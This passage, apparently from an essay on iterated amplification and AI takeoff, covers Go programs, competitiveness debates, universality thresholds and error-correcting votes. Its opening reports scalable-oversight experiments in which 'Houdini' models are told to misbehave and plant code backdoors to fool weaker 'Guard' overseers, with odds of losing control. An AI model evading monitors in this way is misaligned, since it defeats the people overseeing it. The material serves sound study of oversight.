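The Debate figure looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The chance of success generally falls further as the gap grows. In Backdoor Code, stronger models did better mainly because they produced working faults more often. Their working faults were no more likely to fool the reviewer than weaker models' were.

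Whether smaller steps help depends on which side has the advantage when Guard and Houdini have equal general ability. Suppose skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, Guards have a 1,500-point advantage at equal ability, and the model to be controlled is 2,000 points above the first overseer in general ability. With a single step, the Houdini leads by 500 points, and oversight succeeds about 5 percent of the time. With ten steps of 200 points, each Guard leads by 1,300 points, and the whole chain succeeds more than 99 percent of the time.

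Making the steps even smaller eventually lowers the chance of success, because every Guard has to win and each extra step adds a game that could be lost. With a thousand steps of 2 points each, the chance of success falls to about 84 percent, and with ten thousand steps it falls to about 17 percent. Engels and colleagues derive a formula that gives a best step size of about 174 points when Guards have a very large advantage. When neither side has an advantage, a single step is best. For a 400-point gap, the chance of success is then about 9 percent with one step and 6 percent with two. A single step also appears to be best when Houdinis have the advantage, because the Guard will probably lose each extra game.

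The calculation assumes that the games are independent. Ten thousand checks of almost identical models would not be independent, so the drop with very small steps is probably exaggerated. But dependence could also make matters worse, since a Guard that had already been fooled might train a successor with the same blind spot. The team ran only single games between pairs of models and calculated the results for chains. They also told the Houdinis to misbehave, and a model that learned to misbehave during training might act differently.

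More importantly for iterated amplification, each Guard was an ordinary weaker model, not an amplified team. Such a team could have the kind of advantage that makes small steps useful. The low success rates therefore do not predict how well amplification would work, but they do show that keeping each overseer close to its successor is not enough without such an advantage.

The pace of the cycles affects safety too. Engels and colleagues consider a developer who runs a whole chain of this kind at regular intervals. If each run carries a 1 percent risk of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control falls to one half after 69 runs. That takes almost six years at one run a month and about ten weeks at one run a day.

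### Whether rivals would get ahead

Even a gradual loop would not make takeoff gradual if another method were far ahead of it. Competitiveness is how close a safe training method comes to the cost and performance of the best unsafe one. Hubinger divides it into two parts. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished AI could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. He thinks amplification by imitation could be competitive to train for mainly intellectual work, such as general decision-making, but probably not for fine motor control. Training might also become too slow if models kept failing the safety checks between cycles.

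If amplification only matches other methods, machine learning in general sets the pace of progress, and the loop's small steps add little to the case for a gradual takeoff. If it lags behind them, the developers of less safe systems set the pace. Amplification's own steps would determine how fast the frontier moved only if it clearly outperformed the alternatives. Christiano has the more modest aim of making a safe method good enough that developers have little reason to choose an unsafe one.

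Yudkowsky worries about a "dangerous delay" between the first AI that could do great harm and the first that could imitate people well enough for Christiano's method. He also expects safety to slow development in other ways. Suppose a developer wants a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. The developer can easily test whether a program solves the cube and train an AI to write one that does. Checking that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals, is much harder, and a careless team can skip it. Yudkowsky thinks such difficulties could easily add two years to a safe project.

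Yudkowsky also thought the method might use far too much computing power. To guard against dishonest imitators, Christiano had once suggested training many AIs to predict what a person would do, so that at least one would be honest, and testing them against reality wherever they disagreed. Yudkowsky took this to mean a million predictors, and so a million times the computing power. He could accept a ratio "more like 20-1". Christiano replied that he had offered the idea only as one possible approach, had since become pessimistic about it, and now preferred others. He was stricter than Yudkowsky about overhead, writing that "even a 10x slowdown is almost totally doomed".

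These factors translate into rough delays. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. If developers' computing power grows at that rate, those using a safe method that needs ten times as much for the same result will be about 20 months behind an equally well-funded rival. A factor of 20 puts them about 26 months behind, and a factor of a million about ten years. Even a 20-month delay could be decisive if AI had begun to speed up its own development.

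A reader called Ofer guessed at a much longer delay in the comments on Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2019). Ofer imagined OpenAI trying to build AGI as soon as it could on a budget of $10 million a year, and estimated how much longer it would take to build an equally general AI safely by iterated amplification. Ofer put the odds at 3 percent that it would take at most 10 percent longer, 5 percent that it would take at most twice as long, 30 percent for at most ten times as long, and 60 percent for at most a hundred times as long.

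Ofer was considering a narrow version of the method, in which distillation uses only supervised learning and whatever is needed to make it safe, and acknowledged that broader versions might do better. Ofer's pessimism came from a general expectation that developers who can use any learning system will beat those who can use only trusted ones. Another commenter, Wei Dai, agreed, reasoning that someone who optimises only for efficiency will usually get more of it than someone who must also optimise for safety. Ofer knew of no strong evidence either way, so the figures are better treated as one informed person's doubts than as a measurement.

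Christiano was more optimistic. Ofer quoted a 2017 post in which Christiano put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually train safe, state-of-the-art reinforcement learning agents at "perhaps as high as 50%". In the same discussion, Christiano put the chance that things would be fine without any coordination at about 50%. Wei Dai asked what "fine" meant and whether the figure covered all AI risks or only some.

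Ofer concluded that amplification would probably need help from governments, and suggested that the world might have to stop letting anyone with $10 million buy millions of hours of computing time. Such rules could keep faster methods from getting far ahead. But takeoff would then be gradual largely because of the rules, and only as long as governments could enforce them.

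## Go programs as the test case both sides cite

For decades, the best programs for the board game Go were far weaker than professionals. In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game through a loop much like iterated amplification. It began with random moves and passed the best human players within days. Yudkowsky and Christiano both discuss it as evidence about takeoff but draw very different lessons from it.

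### How AlphaGo Zero trains itself

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single neural network that takes in the board and produces a probability for each possible move and a forecast of who will win. Before each move in training, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, a procedure called tree search. Each simulation favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the average value of every move that led there.

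The search usually finds much stronger moves than the network alone. Suppose that early in a game the network gives a move a probability of 10 percent, but the search likes the resulting positions enough to spend 800 of its 1,600 simulations on it. Training then pushes the network towards giving that move 50 percent. Once the game is over, training also pushes the network's forecasts towards the actual result. The improved network guides the next search, and the process repeats. Training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

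(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The network's forecast of the result is v, and the actual result, z, is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so (z − v)² penalises wrong forecasts. The middle term penalises differences between the network's move probabilities, p, and those from the search, π. The last term penalises large values of the network's parameters, θ.

Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* compares this loop with his own proposal:

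| Iterated amplification | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|
| The current model | The network, with its move probabilities and forecasts |
| Amplification | Tree search, which consults the network many times |
| Distillation | Training the network to pick the search's moves without searching |
| Fixed point | Play that further search no longer improves |

A reader later criticized this account on two points. Christiano describes the amplification step as tree search plus a "rollout" to see who wins. In computer Go, a rollout is a fast, random game that a program plays to the end to estimate who is ahead, and AlphaGo Zero does not use them (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). The critic also thought Christiano's wording suggested that the network was trained first and combined with search afterwards, when search was part of training from the start. Neither correction weakens the analogy, and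 the second strengthens it, because in iterated amplification the model and the amplified system also improve together.

Anthony, Tian and Barber had published nearly the same method a few months earlier in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). They called it expert iteration, with the search as a slow expert and the network as a fast apprentice. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes it as a version of policy iteration, an older method that repeatedly evaluates a way of acting and improves it.

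Anthony and colleagues tested their method on Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They explain that the search's lead over the current network limits how good the next network can be, and the quality of the imitation determines how close it gets to that limit. Their early networks failed to match the search's best move nearly half the time. Yet after further training, a network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. This supports Christiano's view that the loop does not need perfect imitation.

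Their results also show that one cycle can produce a large improvement. A search guided by the trained network beat the original search in 97 percent of games, a gain of about 600 Elo points. By comparison, the original search with twice as many simulations beat the standard version in only 56 percent of games, a gain of about 40 points. The original search had no network to guide it, so this first improvement was probably unusually large.

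### Smooth progress past human level

Silver and colleagues first trained AlphaGo Zero for about three days, during which it played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it outperformed AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for several months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's AI chips to AlphaGo Lee's 48.

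A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. It reached the level of AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, after 21 days. At the end it beat Master by 89 games to 11. The team then rated the programs in a tournament with five seconds for each move:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
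| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

*truth from zero* (2017), a blog post on the Go and chess results, puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players, whose ratings would then be a little under 3,700.

AlphaGo Zero's rating curve had no sudden jump at human level or anywhere else. Silver and colleagues report that learning "progressed smoothly", and Silver and Hassabis write that each iteration improved performance "by a small amount". The program saved a new version of the network after every 1,000 training updates, but adopted it only if it won more than 55 percent of 400 test games against the current best, which corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points. The best version played 25,000 games per iteration, so the three-day run had about 196 iterations, or one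 every 22 minutes. At that rate, the program went from random play to surpassing AlphaGo Lee in about a hundred iterations.

Progress was less even in particular skills, which a smooth overall rating can hide. After 3 hours AlphaGo Zero played greedily to capture stones, like a human beginner, and after 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and influence. But it didn't learn ladders, a simple capturing sequence that people learn early, until much later in training.

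The gains also seem to have slowed. If the program matched Master after 21 days, the next 19 days added only about 330 points. This estimate is rough because the training curve and the final tournament used different amounts of thinking time.

### Why the steps were small

In AlphaGo Zero, search raised the finished program's rating by 2,130 points, which implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The usual argument for small steps assumes that amplification adds only a modest gain. The tournament allowed about twelve times as much thinking time as training did, so the gain during training was probably smaller, but still far more than the 35 points needed to replace the best version.

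The gain from amplification, a, and the loss in distillation, d, were both large, and the network improved by the small difference between them. Each step was small because the network absorbed only a little of the search's advantage. A network that learned much more from each round could have taken far larger steps. Even after 40 days, the bare network was probably several hundred points below the best humans, so the program still needed search during play to surpass them.

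In a separate experiment, Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of games, so any difference in strength came from the design. Switching to a newer type of network raised the resulting Go program's rating by more than 600 points, and combining the separate networks for choosing moves and forecasting winners into one added about 600 more. A loop can therefore progress smoothly while a design change by its developers produces a jump from one system to the next.

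### What Yudkowsky and Hanson concluded

Yudkowsky thought the result favoured his side of the argument with Hanson. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, he pointed out that a fairly simple program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. He understood Hanson to expect that accumulated knowledge and specialised parts from many companies would prevent one laboratory from pulling far ahead, but DeepMind had needed neither.

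Yudkowsky also stressed how quickly Go programs improved. Within two years, they went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. AlphaGo Zero did not redesign its own learning algorithm, so he concluded that progress could look like "foom" even without such self-improvement. He acknowledged that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself, and that AlphaGo was not a general AI. But he thought a narrow program should not have advanced this way if progress normally required many specialised parts and a large market.

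Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that outperform people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He expected that a system able to do most of the work in an economy would need a complicated combination of such tools, so finding another one was little evidence that a small team could outgrow the rest of the world. He compared the discovery to a large terrorist attack, which is technically evidence that attacks are getting worse, though every day without one is evidence that they aren't.

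DeepMind soon applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *truth from zero* reports that AlphaZero played the champion chess program Stockfish, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none. This showed that the method worked beyond Go, but only in other games with fixed rules and clear results.

One reader of Hanson's reply said that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would move him towards Yudkowsky's view. AlphaGo Zero alone could not settle whether this would happen, or whether competing developers would reach similar ability. Language models have since become much more capable and general with a fairly simple basic design, which favours Yudkowsky on the first question. But several companies have built models of similar ability, as Hanson would have expected.

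### Christiano's explanation

Christiano's main explanation is that hardly anyone had invested in computer Go, so a well-funded team could make a lot of progress quickly. In a September 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he compared AlphaGo with the previous trend, in which Go programs had improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year from 1980 to 2015. He estimated that AlphaGo Fan was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, and that about one of those stones came from extra computing power during play. By this estimate, AlphaGo Fan was close to the trend.

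Yudkowsky suspected that people had chosen stones as the unit in hindsight because that made the progress look predictable. He asked how the history of chess would look measured in pawn handicaps. Christiano said that by a stone he meant a fixed Elo difference, which DeepMind put at 230 points, and that the trend line came from a report written before AlphaGo.

He then did the calculation in Elo points, which made AlphaGo Zero look much less ordinary. He put it about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for better hardware during play and a little more because self-play tends to exaggerate differences at the top. Even so, his final best guess was about ten years, which he admitted was much larger than the five he had first suggested.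 At the same rate, the two changes in network design were equal to about six years of progress.

Christiano offered chess as a comparison because programmers had worked on it much more intensively than on Go. He pointed to a yearly list of chess program ratings and doubted that the arrival of neural networks would stand out as a large jump, but he acknowledged that the list ended too early to show their full effect. Yudkowsky guessed, without much confidence, that chess progress had jumped somewhat with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, then levelled off and jumped again with DeepMind's programs.

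Christiano expects such jumps to become rarer as a field attracts money and staff, as AI has. But he agreed that if AI systems improved AI the way AlphaZero improved at games, it "would happen extremely fast". Go supports his claim that progress within a training run can be smooth, but it also shows that a new system can arrive a decade ahead of the trend.

### The dispute over EfficientZero

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over EfficientZero, a descendant of AlphaGo Zero that learns to play Atari video games. It has to learn how each game works, then search through its predictions of what will happen next. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), which introduced it, reports that after two hours of play per game its median score was 116 percent of a human player's, and that it beat the human in 14 of 26 games. DQN, an earlier program from DeepMind, had a median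 of 96 percent after 500 times as much play.

Yudkowsky said that EfficientZero's result, if true, seemed to falsify Christiano's view. DeepMind had put serious effort into this kind of AI, which Yudkowsky considered especially relevant to AGI, yet another team had apparently made a large jump. He asked how much more play the earlier programs would need to match EfficientZero, because a higher score alone did not show how far ahead it was. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated about four times as much.

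Christiano found that believable, though he suspected the true figure was higher. He guessed the amount of play required had fallen fourfold, then twofold, then fourfold in successive years, a 32-fold improvement in three years. Another fourfold gain on a benchmark only a few years old would not be shocking. A small academic group held the previous record, and he thought combining two existing methods would already have beaten it. He would have been more surprised if DeepMind had made a comparable effort and failed.

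Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's view depended on powerful AI coming from a mainstream, profitable line of research. Christiano agreed. A major AI application that came from a clever idea in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. For example, he would be surprised if the Atari method turned out to be crucial for making robots work.

Yudkowsky answered that the breakthrough to AGI might likewise come from researchers who had received little attention or funding. He also objected that Christiano could not dismiss a jump because the field was small and still count smooth progress on other unprofitable benchmarks as evidence for his view. Christiano replied that most things improve gradually when many people work on them, and offered to bet on future results. Yudkowsky's objection seems right. Christiano's theory is about crowded, valuable fields, so Atari and Go are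 weak tests of it, whatever the results.

### A finished game has a winner

Go also differs from most of the work people want advanced AI to do. Every game ends, and the rules determine who won. Christiano and colleagues say the key difference between expert iteration and iterated amplification is that amplification has no such external objective and relies on human judgement instead.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Charlie Steiner argued that the result of each game keeps AlphaGo Zero's predictions from drifting away from reality. Another commenter suggested that amplification has a similar anchor, because a person eventually answers the simplest questions without help. Steiner replied that a game produces a winner even when both players move at random, which gives AlphaGo Zero a signal that amplification lacks. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely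 to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the 2018 puzzle experiments.

Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, explains how the correction works. Suppose the network wrongly rates a losing position as excellent. The search will steer towards it, but as the program looks further ahead, it finds worse positions than expected and lowers the rating. Mennen thinks iterated amplification should work the same way, with each round of amplification repairing the damage from the previous distillation.

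The amplified system may be unable to recognise the damage. Suppose the planner who designs the bus network always forgets people who work at night. Her apprentices learn to forget them too, and a larger team of apprentices produces a more polished plan with the same gap. The mistake goes unnoticed unless somebody thinks to check for it or passengers complain once the buses are running.

Outside feedback can also be slow. AlphaGo Zero could play 25,000 games in about 22 minutes, while Christiano and colleagues note that it may take years to judge an economic policy. The speed of progress in Go is therefore a better guide to tasks with quick, reliable checks, such as much of mathematics and programming, than to tasks that depend on human judgement or slow events. A loop without such checks could still run quickly, but its developers would find it harder to tell whether it was improving.

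### How performance scales in board games

DeepMind's curves came from only two training runs, whereas Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones looked for jumps in performance as training used more computing power, which might mean that a model had discovered some key insight, but found none. Very small amounts of training produced play no better than random, but beyond that point the best models gained about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power, until they reached perfect play. A player with twice as much training as its opponent won roughly two-thirds of games.

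A simple model produces the same odds. Each player draws random numbers, one for each unit of computing power, and the player with the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent has a two-thirds chance of winning. Jones, who credits Christiano with pointing this out, suggests that a Hex player may in effect have a pool of strategies that grows with its computing power, but says the match may be a coincidence.

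Jones also measured how training trades off against search during play. For each tenfold increase in training, a program could reach the same level with about 15 times less search. Developers could therefore run a much longer search on today's model to estimate how well a more heavily trained model would play with an ordinary search. If this held outside games, they could study some future abilities before those were available with an ordinary search. But the benefits of search levelled off for each model, which would limit how far ahead developers could look.

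Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similarly smooth curves in Connect Four and Pentago, two games in which players try to form lines. Playing strength rose in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.55, or about 220 Elo points for each tenfold increase. This was less than half the gain in Hex, and they could not explain the difference. The curves flattened only near perfect play. In all three games, steady gains in rating required exponential growth in compute, so a program's rate of improvement depended on how fast its developers could add compute.

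But larger networks do not always help. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained AlphaZero on checkers and Oware, an African board game, and found that playing strength rose with network size and then fell. Oware programs with different training settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play was not the limit.

They explain this by how often positions recur in the training games. In Connect Four and Pentago, games branch into a vast number of endings, so any one late position is rare. Games of checkers and Oware more often converge on the same few endings. Larger networks became better at these common late positions but worse at the early ones, which matter more for winning. Iterated amplification could have a similar problem. Christiano and colleagues note that the mix of training questions determines how a model allocates its capacity, so if easy subquestions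 dominated the mix, a larger model could become better at those and worse at the decisions that the whole answer depends on.

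## Ceilings and thresholds in amplification

AlphaGo Zero kept improving for 40 days because its search kept finding better moves than its network did alone. An amplification loop stops improving at its fixed point, where a team of copies does no better than one copy. It stops sooner if each cycle of training loses as much capability as the team adds.

The remedy for a ceiling depends on its cause. If training loses too much, the developers can try a larger network or more examples. If the team has nothing to add, even perfect training wouldn't help, and the developers would have to change the workers, how much time each has, or how they cooperate. Yudkowsky suspects that this second kind of ceiling is low.

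### A Go network that stops improving

In his critique of Christiano's proposal, Yudkowsky imagines a recurrent neural network that can process the same Go position repeatedly and chooses a somewhat better move the longer it runs. A developer trains a second network to predict the first one's internal state after 100 passes. The first network then starts from that predicted state and runs for another 200 passes, and the second network learns to predict the result.

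This looks like amplification followed by distillation, but if the original network's play stops improving after 300 passes, the loop only reaches the same level sooner. The network gets no information about whether it is winning, so it has no outside signal to push it further. AlphaGo Zero got that signal from the results of finished games.

Yudkowsky concludes that amplification can only bring out ability that the original system would have reached by running for long enough. Christiano accepts this, saying that amplification works no better than letting a person think for an unlimited time. He doesn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects people to eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions they face, even if each person has only a short time.

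The last part of that reply is the weakest. A person who thinks about a problem for a year remembers what she understood months earlier, but a team working in one-day shifts has to pass that understanding from one shift to the next.

### Workers who last one day

Christiano's plan at the time limited each simulated person to a day's work, because developers could not collect enough examples if each one took a month. Yudkowsky said he would worry less about a civilisation of long-lived Christianos. His second example therefore uses workers who each start the day knowing only arithmetic, are bright enough to understand algebra by the evening, and then disappear. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation.

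Hessian-free optimisation trains neural networks using second derivatives, which describe how quickly a slope is changing, without writing out the full table of them. For a network with a million parameters, that table would have a trillion entries. Yudkowsky chose this method as an example because it has no everyday metaphor. A teacher can explain a single second derivative as acceleration, but Yudkowsky doubted that any such comparison would let someone who doesn't understand calculus use the method in an engineering design, and he thought that person would be even less likely to invent it. He also wasn't sure that workers with an IQ of 90 and one day each would ever discover fire or invent the wheel.

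Workers can leave notes for their successors, but reading takes time. If a worker has eight hours and needs six to catch up, two are left for new work. As the notes pile up, catching up eventually takes all eight hours, and the team stops making progress, however many workers join it. Better summaries would delay this point, and so would dividing the notes so that nobody has to read them all, though that works only if the problem itself can be divided.

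Some skills may not divide at all, and Wei Dai gives translation as an example. A fluent translator cannot list the rules she follows, so a team in which nobody sees a whole sentence will translate worse than she does. After enough rounds of splitting, the team may only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary. Christiano accepts such losses as long as the team can still learn what it needs from outside sources, including human experts. He also argues that a team can divide up anything that people can state formally, including calculus, because intuition is only a faster way to reach the results that the formal rules would give.

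Yudkowsky grants that a crowd could produce the right answer. People could run an advanced AI by following rules for writing symbols on paper, without understanding it. He compares them to an immortal dog trained to do the same. But their good intentions would make no difference, because none of them could tell whether the AI was using its discoveries for good or evil. He wants the workers to understand the method that gets them past the ceiling.

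Christiano agreed that amplification fails if it gains ability through this kind of blind computation. He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far people can divide up intellectual work, and that the obvious way to settle it was to "actually run the experiment". He wanted to find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed, since inventing algorithms like Hessian-free optimisation was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. AI systems have since invented new algorithms, but not under Yudkowsky's conditions.

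### The universality threshold

The two men disagree, in effect, about whether people working in short shifts are above a universality threshold. This is a supposed level of ability above which a system can solve any relevant problem, given enough time and copies. A system below it gets stuck, and more time or copies don't help. *Towards formalizing universality* asks whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some kinds of reasoning work but are fundamentally beyond human understanding. How far iterated amplification can go seems to depend on the answer.

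The idea is older than Christiano's proposal. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asked whether there is a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit. Experience suggested there was no such level, since programs such as Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko had seemed to learn well for a while and then stall. Many researchers had come to call unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy".

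Hall nevertheless concluded that a universal level exists, mainly because of the history of science. Every scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, but the scientific community shows no sign of a limit to what it can learn. Hall argued that if people can build a machine as intelligent as one person, they can build one that does the work of the whole community.

Science is a kind of amplification, in which many limited workers pass on their results. But scientists study for years before they contribute anything, whereas Yudkowsky's workers have a day. Science is therefore good evidence that long-lived people can keep making progress together, but much weaker evidence that people working in one-day shifts could do the same.

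Hall also distinguished human-level ability from universality. People might build an AI as capable as themselves, and that AI might build another equally capable one, without either being able to build a better one. Hall suspected that the average person falls just short of the threshold. He wondered whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would only get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 would improve itself exponentially. If so, a loop could pass average human ability without dramatic change and reach the threshold later.

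The threshold matters for takeoff because one amplification loop could stall while another, with a slightly better starting model or two days per worker instead of one, keeps improving. Amplification could then itself produce a sudden change in capability, although part of its appeal was that it would avoid one.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* examines when technologies improve abruptly. Most improve smoothly, because engineers can leave out some of the parts and still get a useful result. Guns, for example, started out worse than crossbows and got better through a long series of improvements. Nuclear weapons arrived abruptly because a chain reaction needs every part in place. Aircraft did too, but largely because so few people were working on them. Many people are working on AI, so a jump would require a threshold more like the one for nuclear weapons.

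The essay argues that the usual argument for an intelligence explosion does not establish such a threshold. An AI better than people at everything could presumably improve itself very quickly, but this doesn't show how progress would speed up before that point. A jump in capability requires a sharp boundary between systems that "fizzle out" after a few improvements and systems that keep finding more.

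### How sudden the change would be

A toy model helps here. Suppose each cycle multiplies ability by

(1 + gain) × (1 − loss)

If amplification adds 20 percent and training then loses 10 percent, each cycle multiplies ability by 1.08, and ten cycles multiply it by 2.16. If training instead loses 20 percent, the factor is 0.96, and ten cycles leave the model with 66 percent of its original ability. In practice, developers who noticed the decline would keep the old model, so the loop would stall.

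With a gain of 20 percent, the break-even loss is 16.7 percent. Ability grows if the loss is below this threshold and shrinks if it is above, but the change is slow near the threshold. At a loss of 17 percent, ten cycles reduce ability by about 4 percent. At 16 percent, they raise it by about 8 percent, and ability takes 87 cycles to double.

In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano said he expects AI that is mediocre at self-improvement to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky objected that feedback loops don't work that way. He gave the example of the neutron multiplication factor, which is the average number of new fissions that each fission in a reactor causes, and pointed to the huge difference between a factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001.

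The difference takes many generations to appear. After 1,000 generations, the first reaction has shrunk to 37 percent of its original size and the second has grown 2.7-fold. After 10,000, the first has almost died out and the second is about 22,000 times its original size. A neutron generation can last a tiny fraction of a second, but 1,000 training cycles at one a week would take 19 years.

A sudden jump therefore needs a gain that rises steeply with ability, as well as a threshold. Suppose training always loses 10 percent. Amplification adds 12 percent when ability is 100, and this percentage rises in proportion to ability, reaching 24 percent at 200.

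| Cycles completed | Ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 114 |
| 20 | 176 |
| 25 | 334 |
| 30 | about 4,120 |

Extrapolating from the first ten cycles would have predicted an ability of about 150 after thirty. The steps also become large, with the thirtieth cycle alone multiplying ability by 2.6.

In this example, gain and loss cancel out at an ability of about 93. This fixed point is a threshold because amplification helps stronger models more than weaker ones, so a model slightly above it keeps improving and a model slightly below it keeps getting worse. If amplification helped stronger models less, models on either side would move towards the fixed point, and it would be a ceiling.

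Growth could accelerate, because stronger models may be better at dividing up problems and using one another's answers, and they may speed up AI research itself. But the gains from a team may also run out, as the gains from search eventually did for each of Jones's Hex programs. A real loop could accelerate for a while and then level off.

### Chimpanzees and humans

The best-known evidence that a small improvement can have enormous effects comes from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have almost the same genes, and their last common ancestor lived about five million years ago. Hall calculated that enough humans are born in about eight hours to replace the entire chimpanzee population, then about 100,000. He added that chimpanzees would never create an AI even as intelligent as a chimpanzee, no matter how long they worked on it. This suggests that our ancestors crossed some mental threshold.

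Christiano answers in "Takeoff Speeds" that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for usefulness. When a process optimises one quantity, that quantity tends to change gradually, while others can change very fast. AI developers will optimise for usefulness directly, so he expects it to rise more smoothly. If universality is valuable, they will also try to get it early, even if that means higher costs or slower systems, so the first universal AI would be weak. Christiano suspected that developers were already able to build universal AIs in 2018, but that these would have been too slow to be worth building.

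Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are useless because they are not general. Evolution did not select humans for nuclear engineering either, but brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals later proved able to design reactors. Natural selection had time to add only a limited number of genes, so a fairly small change in design must be able to bring a huge range of abilities at once. He argues that such designs exist whatever evolution was selecting for, and that AI developers could come across one too.

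He also conceded that gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, may follow a smoother path than evolution did. He found it "very plausibly true" that the first universal AI would be weaker than a human. But he did not think this would give people years to respond. Developers could quickly give the new system 100 times more computing power, and it might have abilities that early humans lacked, such as writing code, doing exact arithmetic and reading its own program.

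Yudkowsky's example shows that such a jump is possible but not that it is likely, because it is a single case and evolution works very differently from AI development. Christiano explains why evolution might have produced no half-competent engineers along the way, but this does not prove that AI developers can build them. Language models have since provided some examples, becoming useful in many fields while still much weaker than people in others. This fits Christiano's expectation better. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which criticises Christiano's answer, describes its own arguments as "quite speculative and uncertain", and writing it moved its author only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

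Part of the human advantage may come from culture, which works much like the toy model. If each generation of chimpanzees forgets as much as it discovers, their knowledge never accumulates. Humans forget slightly less than they discover, so they can accumulate knowledge for thousands of years. Yudkowsky himself gives written language and science as examples of innovations that made returns start to compound.

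On this account, a small difference in ability had enormous effects, but only after many generations. That delay would not reassure Yudkowsky, who argues that the 10,000 years people took to get from improving their own thinking a little to building AI is very short on the timescale of evolution. He suggests that the equivalent for AI might be a month or even an hour. The analogy alone cannot tell us how long the delay would be for AI, because that depends on how long each cycle takes, which we cannot estimate from evolution.

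### Errors and voting

A team of workers who could in principle solve any problem may still fail because their mistakes build up. If H needs ten correct replies to answer each question, an error rate of 1 percent grows to about 63 percent in two cycles. To counter this, Christiano proposes reliability amplification, in which several copies work on the same question and vote on the answer.

Suppose three copies now answer each of the ten subquestions, H takes the majority answer every time, and the next model copies the results perfectly. If the errors are independent, the outcome depends heavily on where the model starts:

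| Error rate at the start | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 7% | 13% |

Every cycle makes the model more reliable if its error rate is below about 3.5 percent and less reliable if it is above that. Using five copies raises the limit to about 11 percent. Reliability therefore has its own threshold, which developers can raise by using more votes.

Distillation limits the extra computation that voting requires. In a full tree with three levels of ten subquestions, three votes on every subquestion would raise the number of calls at the bottom from 1,000 to 27,000. In the distillation loop, each training answer takes 30 calls instead of ten. If the copies have to compare and criticise one another's proposals within a fixed time, voting also leaves each copy less time to work on the problem, so the team may become more reliable but less capable.

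The vote itself can also go wrong. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann studied computers made of unreliable parts, in which three copies of each computation feed into a component that takes the majority result. William Evans and Leonard Schulman (2003) give the error rate when this component is unreliable too. If each copy is wrong with probability a, and the component fails with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

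(1 − ε)(a³ + 3a²(1 − a)) + ε((1 − a)³ + 3a(1 − a)²)

The first part covers cases where most copies are wrong and the component works. The second covers cases where most copies are right but the component reverses the result. If the copies are wrong 10 percent of the time and the component fails 1 percent of the time, the error rate falls to 3.7 percent. If the component instead fails 20 percent of the time, the error rate rises to about 22 percent. When the component fails at least one time in six, voting is less reliable than a single copy, provided each copy is right more than half the time.

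Combining several answers is a minor problem in arithmetic, because a simple program can count identical ones almost perfectly. But two good plans for a bus network will seldom match word for word. A judge has to decide which proposals amount to the same plan and which is best, and an unreliable judge can undo the benefit of asking several planners.

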